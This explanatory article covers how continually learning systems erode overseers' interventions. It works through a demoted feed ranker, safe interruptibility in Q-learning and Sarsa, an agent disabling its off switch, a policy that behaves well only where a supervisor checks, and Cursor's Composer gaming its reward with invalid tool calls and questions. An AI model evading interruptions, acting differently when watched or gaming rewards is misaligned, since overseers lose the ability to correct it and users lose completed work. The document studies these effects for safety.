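# Continually learning systems that adapt around their overseers' interventions

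## Systems that keep learning after release, and how people intervene in them

Many machine-learning systems keep changing after release. A streaming site's video recommender adjusts to what viewers watched this morning. A bank retrains its fraud model on last month's confirmed thefts, and a social network uses its moderators' latest decisions to retrain the classifier that removes abusive posts. These systems are deployed learners, meaning that data from their use continues to change their parameters, the stored numbers that determine how they behave. Each such change is an update.

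An intervention is an action that an overseer takes to correct one of these systems, for example when a recommender promotes harmful videos or a fraud model blocks honest customers. The overseer may be a company's own safety staff, a regulator, a court or an outside auditor. In a program with fixed parameters, a correction normally lasts until somebody alters the program. A system that keeps learning continues to update after the correction, on data that the correction helped to shape, and those updates can restore some of the behaviour the overseer wanted to remove.

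### The update loop

A deployed learner repeats five steps: it serves, logs, computes a training signal, updates and releases. When a viewer opens the app, the video recommender serves them by scoring the candidate videos and showing the top ones. It logs which videos it showed and whether the viewer watched or scrolled past. From the log it computes a training signal, a number for how well each choice turned out, such as 1 for a watched video and 0 for a skipped one. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good outcomes, this number is called the reward, and the rule for choosing actions is called the policy.) An algorithm then updates the parameters, moving them in the direction that would have raised the signal on the logged cases. Release puts the new parameters into service, where they determine what the next viewers see and therefore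 what the next log can contain.

In its simplest version the update takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the recommender keeps, for every video, an estimate of the share of viewers who engage with it, and corrects that estimate after every showing:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the viewer engages and 0 if not. Suppose a video's estimate starts at 5%, but 9% of viewers would actually engage. One engagement lifts the estimate to 5.95%, and one skip lowers it to 4.95%. Although skips are far more common, the estimate climbs on average, passing 6% after about 29 showings and reaching 7.5% after 100.

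### How often systems update

Deployed learners differ greatly in how often they update. Per-interaction learning updates the model after every event, as in the arithmetic above. Under periodic retraining, the operator collects logs for a day, a month or longer, trains a successor and swaps it in, and the parameters stay fixed between swaps. A frozen model learns nothing from its users while in service and changes only when the developer releases a new version.

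A single retraining can change a system considerably. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, compared old models with their retrained successors, using book ratings from 1,488 Goodreads users. The old model was trained on data up to the end of 2013, and its successor was also trained on the 2014 data. To force a difference between the two years, the researchers relabelled half of the books in the 2014 data so that the old model would treat them as unknown titles. They measured how often a book that a user had given five stars appeared among the model's top 20 suggestions. Across three algorithms, retraining raised this hit rate by 18 to 28 percentage points on the 2014 test, but changed it by less than four points, up or down, on the 2013 test. The relabelling inflates the 2014 gain, because a model can't suggest titles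 that are missing from its training data. Still, an overseer who reran only the 2013 test on the new model would have seen almost no change, even though the system now handled current requests very differently.

The best-known AI assistants are frozen models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may collect feedback and use it to train the next version, but nothing a user types changes the model that is answering. That description dates from January 2026, and the companies' own documents show the same arrangement later in the year:

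- Claude: Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights (another word for parameters) behind a model's identifier stay fixed. New weights get a new identifier.
- ChatGPT: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new models as dated releases, and for software developers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers snapshots that hold one version of the model in place.
- Grok: SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) presents a numbered version, released in August after a training run of its own.

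In November, Liu (2026) could still assume, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, that developers train a language model once and then freeze it. Liu's experiment was a laboratory exception, in which an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. A commercial exception is the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. It has trained its Composer model on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

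A fixed model name does not guarantee a frozen model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June the company updated "chat-latest", a name that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT is currently using, so a developer who calls that name can get a different model without changing any code. Conversely, an assistant with a memory feature can recall a user's name without any change to its parameters, because it is looking up stored text. The difference matters for correction because an operator can delete stored text, but, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one learned habit from a model's weights. If a company trains each version on feedback about the previous one, the series of versions is itself a deployed learner, though a slow one with developers' tests between updates.

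### Six kinds of intervention

Overseers have six main ways to change what a deployed learner does. The examples below are typical cases from recommendation, fraud detection and content moderation.

| Intervention | Recommender | Fraud model | Moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override: replace the action the system chose, at the moment of acting | An editor swaps the top video for another | An analyst releases a payment that the model blocked | A moderator restores a post that the classifier removed |
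| Constraint: set a standing limit on inputs, outputs or measured results | No feed may hold more than two posts from one account | The model may block at most 1% of payments a day | Error rates in any two languages must lie within two points of each other |
| Demotion: lower the score of a class of items | The ranker halves the scores of sensational health videos | Alerts about very small payments move down the analysts' queue | Suspected spam moves to the bottom of the replies |
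| Removed input: take away a piece of information | The operator deletes users' ages | The bank deletes customers' postcodes | The network deletes the author's location |
| Changed reward: alter what training counts as success | Survey answers count alongside clicks | A missed theft counts in proportion to the money lost | A wrongful removal counts double |
| Audit: measure the system against a standard | Researchers run test accounts and count what appears | A regulator compares refusal rates between districts | Specialists judge a sample of decisions afresh |

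These interventions enter the loop at different steps. An override or a demotion acts at serving, changing what reaches the user but not the learned scores. Removing an input affects both serving and training, since the operator has to retrain the model without it. A constraint can apply at either step. Changing the reward affects only the training signal, so it has no effect until the next update, or until the next version if the model is frozen. An audit changes behaviour only through the corrections people make in response to its findings.

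Each of the six interventions holds one part of the system fixed, while the learning updates continue to adjust everything else.

### What routing around is

Routing around is the loss of some or all of an intervention's effect because later updates respond to the intervention. We can make this precise by comparing two copies of a system that start from the same point and go through the same update process, with the intervention applied to only one. The difference between them on the first day is the intervention's initial effect, and the difference after further updates is the effect that remains. The system has routed around the intervention if the difference has shrunk because the updates changed one copy's behaviour in a way that they did not change the other's.

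A feed with 30 slots shows how large the loss can be. The feed belongs to a social network whose safety staff want less borderline material, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules without quite doing so. The ranker fills the slots in order of estimated engagement, and it has three groups of candidates:

- 20 borderline items that the network's detector recognises, with an engagement rate of 10%;
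- 25 borderline items that the detector misses, with a true rate of 9%, which the ranker at first puts at 5%;
- a large supply of ordinary items at 6%.

On the first day, before the staff intervene, the ranker shows the 20 detected borderline items and fills the other 10 slots with ordinary ones. The staff then halve the detected items' scores to 5%, which puts them below the ordinary items. The undetected borderline items already rank below the ordinary ones, so the feed now contains no borderline material.

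The undetected items then pick up some views through searches, shares or the trial showings that a recommender may give to items it knows little about. The ranker learns from these views and raises its estimate for the items from 5% to 9%, which puts them above all ordinary items. With the demotion in force, all 25 of them enter the feed and ordinary items take the last five slots. Without it, the same learning would have left ordinary items no slots, because the feed would have held the 20 detected items at 10% and 10 of the undetected items at 9%.

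| Borderline items in the feed | Without the demotion | With the demotion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| After the ranker has learned | 30 | 25 | 17% |

An audit on the first day records a complete success, with a cut of 20 borderline items. The lasting cut is five items, or 17%, even though the demotion kept working and none of the detected items came back. In both runs, the ranker learned that the undetected items draw 9%. This added 10 borderline items to the ordinary feed and 25 to the demoted one, because the demotion had cleared slots for them.

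Some weeks after the demotion, the feed had 25 borderline items, and without the demotion it would have had 30. Making this comparison also helps avoid the opposite mistake, which is to compare the 25 only with the 20 items in the feed before the demotion and conclude that the demotion backfired.

How much of the cut survives depends on how many substitutes the detector misses. If it missed five items instead of 25, the demoted feed would end with five borderline items, compared with 25 without the demotion, which is a lasting cut of 80%. With 10 missed items the cut is 67%, and with 30 or more it is zero. A detector that caught every substitute would keep the cut at 100%, however much the ranker learned. The first-day result is the same in all these cases, so the staff can't use it to tell which case they are in.

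Comparing runs with and without the demotion is harder in practice than in a worked example. A company can split its users into two groups and apply the demotion to one, but each group then needs its own copy of the ranker. If a single ranker learns from both groups, what it learns from one affects how it ranks for the other, which obscures the difference the test was meant to measure.

### Four sources of change

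An intervention can also lose its effect for reasons unrelated to the learner's updates. If borderline posts return to a feed, the learner may be the cause, as above, but so may the operator, whose engineers may have replaced the detector or redesigned the page. Users may have noticed that their posts were getting fewer views and reworded their captions until the detector no longer recognised them. Or an outside event, such as an election, may have produced a surge of angry posts.

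Lavoura and colleagues attribute shifts in recommendation to a mix of user behaviour, changes to the system such as a new interface, and outside events. They add that researchers usually cannot tell when or how far a natural shift has occurred. Behaviour can also change when a model's weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a Claude model can change, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The operator makes these changes, and they involve no learning from users.

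The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A freeze halts updates while the system stays in use, which removes the learner's contribution. But it doesn't stop posters from rewording their captions, and it may help thieves, because the fraud model can no longer learn their new methods.

The two-run comparison separates some of these causes. An election affects both copies, so its effect largely cancels out, as does that of a new page design if the operator applies it to both. Users' reactions to the intervention do not cancel, because only posters under the demotion have a reason to reword anything. Separating those reactions from the ranker's learning takes two more runs, with and without the demotion, in which the ranker never updates. If the difference between these two runs shrinks, the users caused it. In the 30-slot example, the two runs would stay at 0 and 20 borderline items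 indefinitely, so the whole loss is due to learning. Real cases are seldom this easy to separate, because an updating ranker also learns from the posts that users have reworded.

### Why no intent is needed

The ranker in the example uses only engagement estimates. It has no aim of showing borderline posts and no information about what the safety staff wanted. On the first day, the demotion cuts the feed's average engagement from 8.7% to 6%. Once the ranker has corrected its estimates, the average is back up to 8.5%, and the items that raised it happen to be borderline. This can occur only if the intervention lowers the training signal, something the intervention does not cover can raise it again, and the updates can find what raises it. All three conditions can hold in a system that has no model of its overseers and is run by a company acting in good faith.

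The same reasoning applies to an assistant that learns from its conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights update according to how satisfied users are. Its developers have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Some users object to a refusal, saying that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that users who object are usually legitimate, and it refuses less and less. This is a thought experiment, and no one has measured the effect in a leading assistant. But it could happen without an attacker or a careless engineer, as long as the assistant is trained on user satisfaction and its safety rule leaves some users dissatisfied.

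## When a system learns from being overridden

The coding assistant in the thought experiment came to refuse less because refusals reduced its reward. Overrides can also reduce a system's reward, and a system that learns over whole sequences of actions can recover that reward by learning to avoid the places where people intervene. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the outdoor trips, and a worker then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so those trips earn nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, and a robot that learns from its own record will stay inside and sort boxes, even though nobody wanted it to stop fetching them.

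### Safe interruptibility

If the rain and the worker count as part of the robot's world, staying indoors is simply the right answer to the task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. For a while it follows an interruption policy, such as "stop" or "go inside", in place of the policy it has learned. In state s, the probability that it takes action a is

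θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a under the learned policy, and π_INT(a | s) is its probability under the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 if state s calls for an interruption, for example because a worker has pressed the stop button, and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

A learner is safely interruptible if it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. More exactly, if all interruptions stopped for good at time t, the gap between the future reward of the best possible policy and that of the learned policy must shrink to zero as t grows. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, under some schedule on which θ rises to 1.

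### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa lacks it

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry, much as the video recommender corrected its engagement estimates:

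Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In both rules, a is the action the system executed in state s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction (0.01 for the recommender). The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. The rules differ in one term. Q-learning uses max Q(s′, ·), the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, while Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′), the estimate for a′, the action the system executed there.

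An example shows the effect of that term. A delivery robot can take a six-step route or an eight-step route, and it receives a reward of 1 on arrival. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and the long one 0.9⁸ = 0.430. On half the trips along the short route, an overseer stops the robot after its third step, which ends the trip with no reward. Nobody stops it on the long route.

At the stopping point the robot is three steps from its destination, so "go on" is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and "stop" is worth nothing. When the overseer steps in, the log records "stop" as the executed action, so the zero counts toward the estimate for "stop" and the estimate for "go on" stays at 0.729. Q-learning passes the higher number back along the route, however often the overseer has intervened. At the fork, three steps earlier, the short route is therefore worth 0.531, and the robot takes it. Sarsa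 passes back the estimate for whichever action occurred, which averages 0.365 and comes to 0.266 at the fork. The long route is worth 0.430, so the Sarsa robot takes it and avoids the stopping point, where the overseer could still stop it.

The override does not have to be frequent to have this effect. The two extra steps reduce the reward's value to the robot by 19%, so the detour has a higher expected value whenever the overseer stops more than 19% of the short trips.

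Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their counterexample for Sarsa is a task in which the learner indefinitely earns 0.9 a step although 1 is available, because the path to the higher reward leads through a state with interruptions. Their repair, Safe Sarsa, defines a′ as an action drawn from the learned policy in the next state, as if nobody had intervened, rather than the action the system executed there. At the stopping point, the delivery robot's learned policy would nearly always continue, so Safe Sarsa passes back about 0.729 and the robot takes the short route again.

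### Which learning objectives respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis from interruptions to any case where the system executes a different action from the one its policy picks. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and probabilities of moving between states. The paper's Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds an action-selection function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when its policy is π.

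For the delivery robot, the function gives "stop" a probability of one half at the stopping point and leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else. The function can also depend on the whole policy, not only on what the policy does in the current state. That lets the model cover an overseer who tests a system in simulation before allowing it to act, as well as standing constraints, worn-out motors and physical damage.

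A policy can gain reward from this function in two ways. It can steer towards states with less supervision, as the Sarsa robot does on its detour, or as a system would by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. A policy can also take a form that doesn't trigger the override, for instance by behaving well only where the overseer looks, and they call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive. In both cases, "incentive" means only that such policies score better on the objective the algorithm optimises.

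They compare four objectives:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies work this way, trying out variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well.
- Bellman optimality requires each Q(s, a) to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning converges to it.
- Virtual policy value uses the next action that the learned policy would take. Virtual Sarsa, which generalises Safe Sarsa, aims at this.
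- Empirical policy value uses the next action that the system really executes, as ordinary Sarsa does.

Without overrides, all four lead to the same optimal behaviour. With them, they separate:

| Objective | Incentive to steer towards less supervised states | Incentive to shape the policy itself | Short route against long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | 0.266 against 0.430 | Long |
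| Bellman optimality | No | No | 0.531 against 0.430 | Short |
| Virtual policy value | No | No | 0.531 against 0.430 | Short |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No | 0.266 against 0.430 | Long |

The Bellman optimality equation does not contain the action-selection function, so its solution is the same with or without overrides. The virtual objective also reduces to the ordinary equations for the unmodified task.

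The empirical objective is a hybrid, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores any override of the current action. If the overseer moves to the fork and stops half of the robot's attempts to set off on the short route, the value of trying that route under reward maximisation is still 0.266, so a reward-maximising robot takes the long one. Sarsa estimates the value of the short route only from trips on which the robot actually set off, so its estimate is 0.531 and the robot keeps choosing the short route. Langlois and Everitt also show that the empirical objective sometimes has no solution.

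Their convergence proofs link the algorithms to the objectives. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the unmodified task, provided the system keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Ordinary Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution.

These results correct the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about a better policy than the one they follow. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they respond to overrides differently from each other. To predict the response, an engineer therefore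 needs to know which objective the algorithm satisfies in the long run.

### A supervisor who checks in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in a small task with a flawed reward. The system first chooses whether to do a job for real or in simulation, and one time in ten it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. Honest work earns 2 points for real and 0 in simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either setting. Before any real job, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, she aborts the real job and the system loses 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps each time, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column follows from the payoffs.

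| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that worked honestly everywhere and chose the real job would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher with a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. The algorithm found this policy without representing deception, since it only moves towards variants that score well, but it needed far more training data than the others. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable, despite their very low rewards, because their repeated attempts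 make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The task has only three working states, and its designers built it to separate the algorithms, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in practice. But it does show that the policy incentive is more than a formal possibility. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment in which a learner learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

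### How the log records an override

Q-learning's protection depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement-learning systems, which use neural networks in place of tables, in a simulated warehouse. The way to the goal led through a corridor where the system had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the end of the episode. A button off the direct path disabled the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy system, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

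But Rainbow did so only after the researchers changed their code. When an interruption replaced the proposed move, "left", with a move into a wall, "up", the learning update had to use "up". If it used "left", Rainbow would mistake the interruption for a feature of the corridor and learn that moving left sometimes fails there.

The delivery robot has the same weakness. Suppose its log always records "go on" at the stopping point, even on trips when the overseer stopped it. Half of those entries lead to no reward, so the estimate for "go on" drops from 0.729 to 0.365. Discounted back to the fork, the estimate is 0.266, so Q-learning takes the detour too.

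This mistake is easy to make in a company, where different teams may own the learner and the override tool. If a recommender writes its log before the editor's tool swaps the top video, the log will record a video that viewers never saw as one they ignored. Some overrides do not correspond to any action the system could take. A worker who picks up a robot and carries it indoors has not made it choose an action, so an engineer has to decide what to log.

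### Neural networks and other algorithms

The convergence proofs apply to learners that store their estimates in a table, where correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, one update changes the estimates for many states, so an override in one state could also lower the estimates for similar states. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) leaves networks to future work and warns that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

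Rainbow's result is evidence that the indifference can survive in a network, but the network was small, with two layers of 100 units, and the grid was at most 10 by 10 cells. The researchers had also turned off multi-step returns, a usual feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before using an estimate of later rewards. They note that with three-step returns the system quickly adapts to changes in its own actions. Any override within those three steps would affect the sum, so an operator who turns the feature on to speed up learning could lose some of the protection.

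Policy-gradient methods pose a bigger problem. They adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to high reward, and they are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement. A2C, which learned to disable its interruptions, is one such method. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on one small task. It behaved unlike any of the four algorithms they had analysed, and they left the explanation for later work.

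### Several learners at once

A safely interruptible learner can still adapt to overrides of other systems. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Although Bob's car is never overridden, it learns from the overrides of Adam's car that tailgating earns more reward. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, he can't brake safely because Bob's car is too close.

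"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" defines a stricter form of safe interruptibility, called dynamic safe interruptibility, for several systems learning at once. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, interruptions must not change how likely each possible next update is. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property if every learner records what all the learners did at each step. Q-learning doesn't have it if each learner records only its own action.

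The proof uses two learners that each receive a reward of 1 when they pick the same option and 0 otherwise. An overseer keeps forcing the first to pick option 0 and the second to pick option 1. The first learner records almost no reward for option 0 and lowers its estimate for that option, although the override of the second learner caused the low reward.

The remedy is to send every learner a shared signal when anyone interrupts one of them, so that all of them can leave that step out of training. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the property. Leaving steps out is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turned out. If an operator deleted every trip that ended badly, the log would contain no bad endings for the system to learn from. A social network whose feed, notifications and advertising all learn separately would need the same kind of signal.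 When moderators override the feed, clicks on notifications may fall, and without the signal the notification model cannot distinguish an override from a change in users' tastes.

### Overrides that a system should learn from

It can be dangerous for a system to ignore every change to its actions, because some changes are damage. In another test by Leike and colleagues, a system could collect gold worth 50 points and pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking the whisky made 90% of its moves random, so it took much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimates the value of each action as if it will follow the best policy from then on. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the flask.

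Langlois and Everitt tested their four algorithms on versions of the whisky and off-switch problems, and each passed only one. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can pass both tests with Q-learning by recording human overrides differently from damage that changes the agent's actions. For an override, the designer logs the executed action, so the learner ignores the override. For damage, the designer logs the proposed action with a poor result, so the learner avoids the damage. This works only if the change to the action depends solely on the current state and the policy's choice there, and if the designer sorts the overrides from the damage in advance.

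An operator may also want the system to learn from overrides, as when a company trains a moderation model on its reviewers' reversals. In robotics, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) deliberately trains a robot to minimise interventions by giving a negative reward to any action that leads a human to intervene. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that a penalty for each override improved training in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. The overseer was a mathematical safety check that never passes an unsafe action, so the policy could avoid the penalty only by proposing actions that the check could verify as safe.

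Human overseers are less thorough. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor that intervened only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. With *RLIF*'s method, the lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. An overseer who saw the number of overrides fall could have concluded that training was going well, even though the craft never landed.

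Many policies avoid interventions unless the overseer intervenes at every wrong action. If she intervenes only in emergencies, many of those policies are useless. Pronovost and colleagues narrow the choice by penalising departures from an earlier policy that can already do the task to some extent, and with this penalty the lander landed. How much the penalty helps depends on the earlier policy. When they used one trained only on the intervention signal, which succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, further training barely changed the result. All their supervisors were simulated.

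### What the theorems establish for a commercial system

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward and that interruptions are outside the task. Commercial overseers often intervene because the reward is wrong, as when a feed earns engagement from borderline posts. Under the theorem, a learner in this case never stops proposing the same posts. The override works only while the company pays people to apply it, and the behaviour returns in full when they stop. The company does benefit from the attempts staying visible and in the same place.

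The theorem also requires the system to keep trying every action in every state, including the actions that people want to prevent. Orseau and Armstrong meet this requirement by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption takes effect with probability θ = 1 − 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, 7% of presses on the stop button would still have no effect, and after a billion, 5%. Replacing the numerator of the fraction with a smaller constant lowers these figures, but the system then explores the interrupted actions more slowly. Riedl and Harrison, in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), object that the method works only if the schedule is slow enough. They propose moving an interrupted system into a simulation where it continues to collect reward, so that it records no loss of reward. Their proposal requires a convincing simulator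 of the system's surroundings.

Few operators would accept a stop button that fails one time in 14. But if the button always works, Q-learning can lose its indifference, depending on when the overrides begin. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates all start at zero and the overseer stops it on every short trip from the first day. The robot never gets to try "go on" at the stopping point, so the estimate there stays at zero and the robot takes the long route. If the overrides begin only after the robot has learned the short route, the estimate stays at 0.729 and the robot keeps taking that route.

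The theorems also assume that the system perceives its situation correctly and that an overseer can interrupt it anywhere. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) construct a case where neither assumption holds. A faulty observation makes a harmful state look like a safe one, nobody can interrupt the system there, and it repeats the wrong action indefinitely. They recommend that such systems always keep some randomness in their choices, although this prevents the systems from quite reaching the optimal policy.

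Many recommenders and classifiers score each decision separately, without estimating later rewards. For them γ is zero, so the term that separates Q-learning from Sarsa vanishes and both rules reduce to the recommender's one-line update. Such a system can't learn to steer towards unsupervised states, because its estimates don't include where an action leads. If its log records what users actually saw, an override doesn't change the estimate for the replaced item. But when an editor replaces posts by hand, the system could still show similar posts in their place, as happened after the demotion in the 30-slot feed.

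Current guidance focuses on the override mechanism itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to put shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't tamper with them and they work when someone uses them. The Sarsa robot, however, never touched its overseer's button. It took the detour because of what it learned from the log.

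An operator can test for this effect without knowing which theorem applies. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the Modified-Action model as a causal diagram with an arrow from the override mechanism to the system's decision rule, which means that changing how overrides work changes which rule is best for the system. To look for that dependence, the operator can adapt the two-run comparison by overriding one copy of the system twice as often as the other and checking what each proposes when nobody intervenes. If the copy with more overrides avoids the places where they happen, the system is learning to get around them.

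## How missing feedback teaches a system what to avoid

When a log records an override wrongly, a learner trains on a misleading outcome, but training can also go wrong when the log records no outcome. Operators often leave cases out of the training data because a record is faulty or nobody knows how the case turned out. This does little harm unless the system's own choices affect which cases are left out. Updates can then steer the system towards situations where nobody scores it.

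### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer edits a programmer's code and calls tools that read files or run commands. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and a training run adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. According to Jackson and colleagues, the cycle takes five hours, which is short enough that nearly all the training data comes from the version being updated.

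The method was tried on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

The training also produced two unwanted habits. One was that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, which looks like ordinary data cleaning, so these attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and scoring them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

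Composer also began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. This was harder to recognise as a fault, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed under this reward, and without a correction the rate of editing falls steeply. Staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. In March, AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) singled out the case as an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted, that took place with actual users and not only in a simulator.

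### What an unscored attempt is worth

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is negative when p is less than one half, so on those tasks a broken call that gets the attempt discarded scores better than an honest attempt.

Take 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and 40 are hard, with a 30% chance.

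| | Tries every task | Breaks its calls on the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts | 100 | 60 |
| Tasks completed | 60 | 48 |
| Success rate among scored attempts | 60% | 80% |
| Total reward | 20 | 36 |

Users get 12 fewer completed tasks, while the reward and the measured success rate both go up.

The model can learn this habit from failures alone. After a failed attempt, a policy-gradient update makes the actions in that attempt less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so the alternatives, including the broken call, become slightly more likely. Attempts that use the broken call never reach training, so their failures never make it less likely.

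Many training methods compare each reward with the average, which can make the problem worse. If the average covers only scored attempts, it starts at 0.2 in the example, and the updates discourage trying any task where 2p − 1 is below 0.2, or p is below 60%. Once the hard tasks have dropped out of the data, the average rises to 0.6 and the threshold to 80%. The updates would then also discourage trying a task with a 70% chance of success.

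If the operator now scores broken calls at −1, the same as a failed attempt, any attempt with some chance of success is worth more than a broken call. But if a question still scores 0, it is worth what a broken call was worth before, so the same 40 tasks now end in questions. An overseer who counts broken calls would see them fall to zero, but users would still get 48 completed tasks. Jackson and colleagues do not report that Composer's questions resulted from the earlier fix, but this example shows how one correction could lead to the next problem.

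A fixed penalty for every question would be a crude remedy. If each question scored −0.5, the model would try any task with more than a 25% chance of success, but it would also stop asking questions it ought to ask. The operator can do better by scoring each question according to what happens afterwards. If the user's answer raises the chance of success on a hard task from 30% to 90%, asking is worth 0.8. If the answer changes nothing, asking is worth −0.4, the same as trying at once. Cursor hasn't published its new reward formula, but Jackson and colleagues expect that as tasks get longer, users will judge a complete outcome more often than a single edit, which would make this kind of scoring easier.

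It still requires a response from the user. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training for code completion, which records a rejection if the user hasn't accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. Every suggestion therefore gets a score, but the system also records a rejection when a programmer is still thinking.

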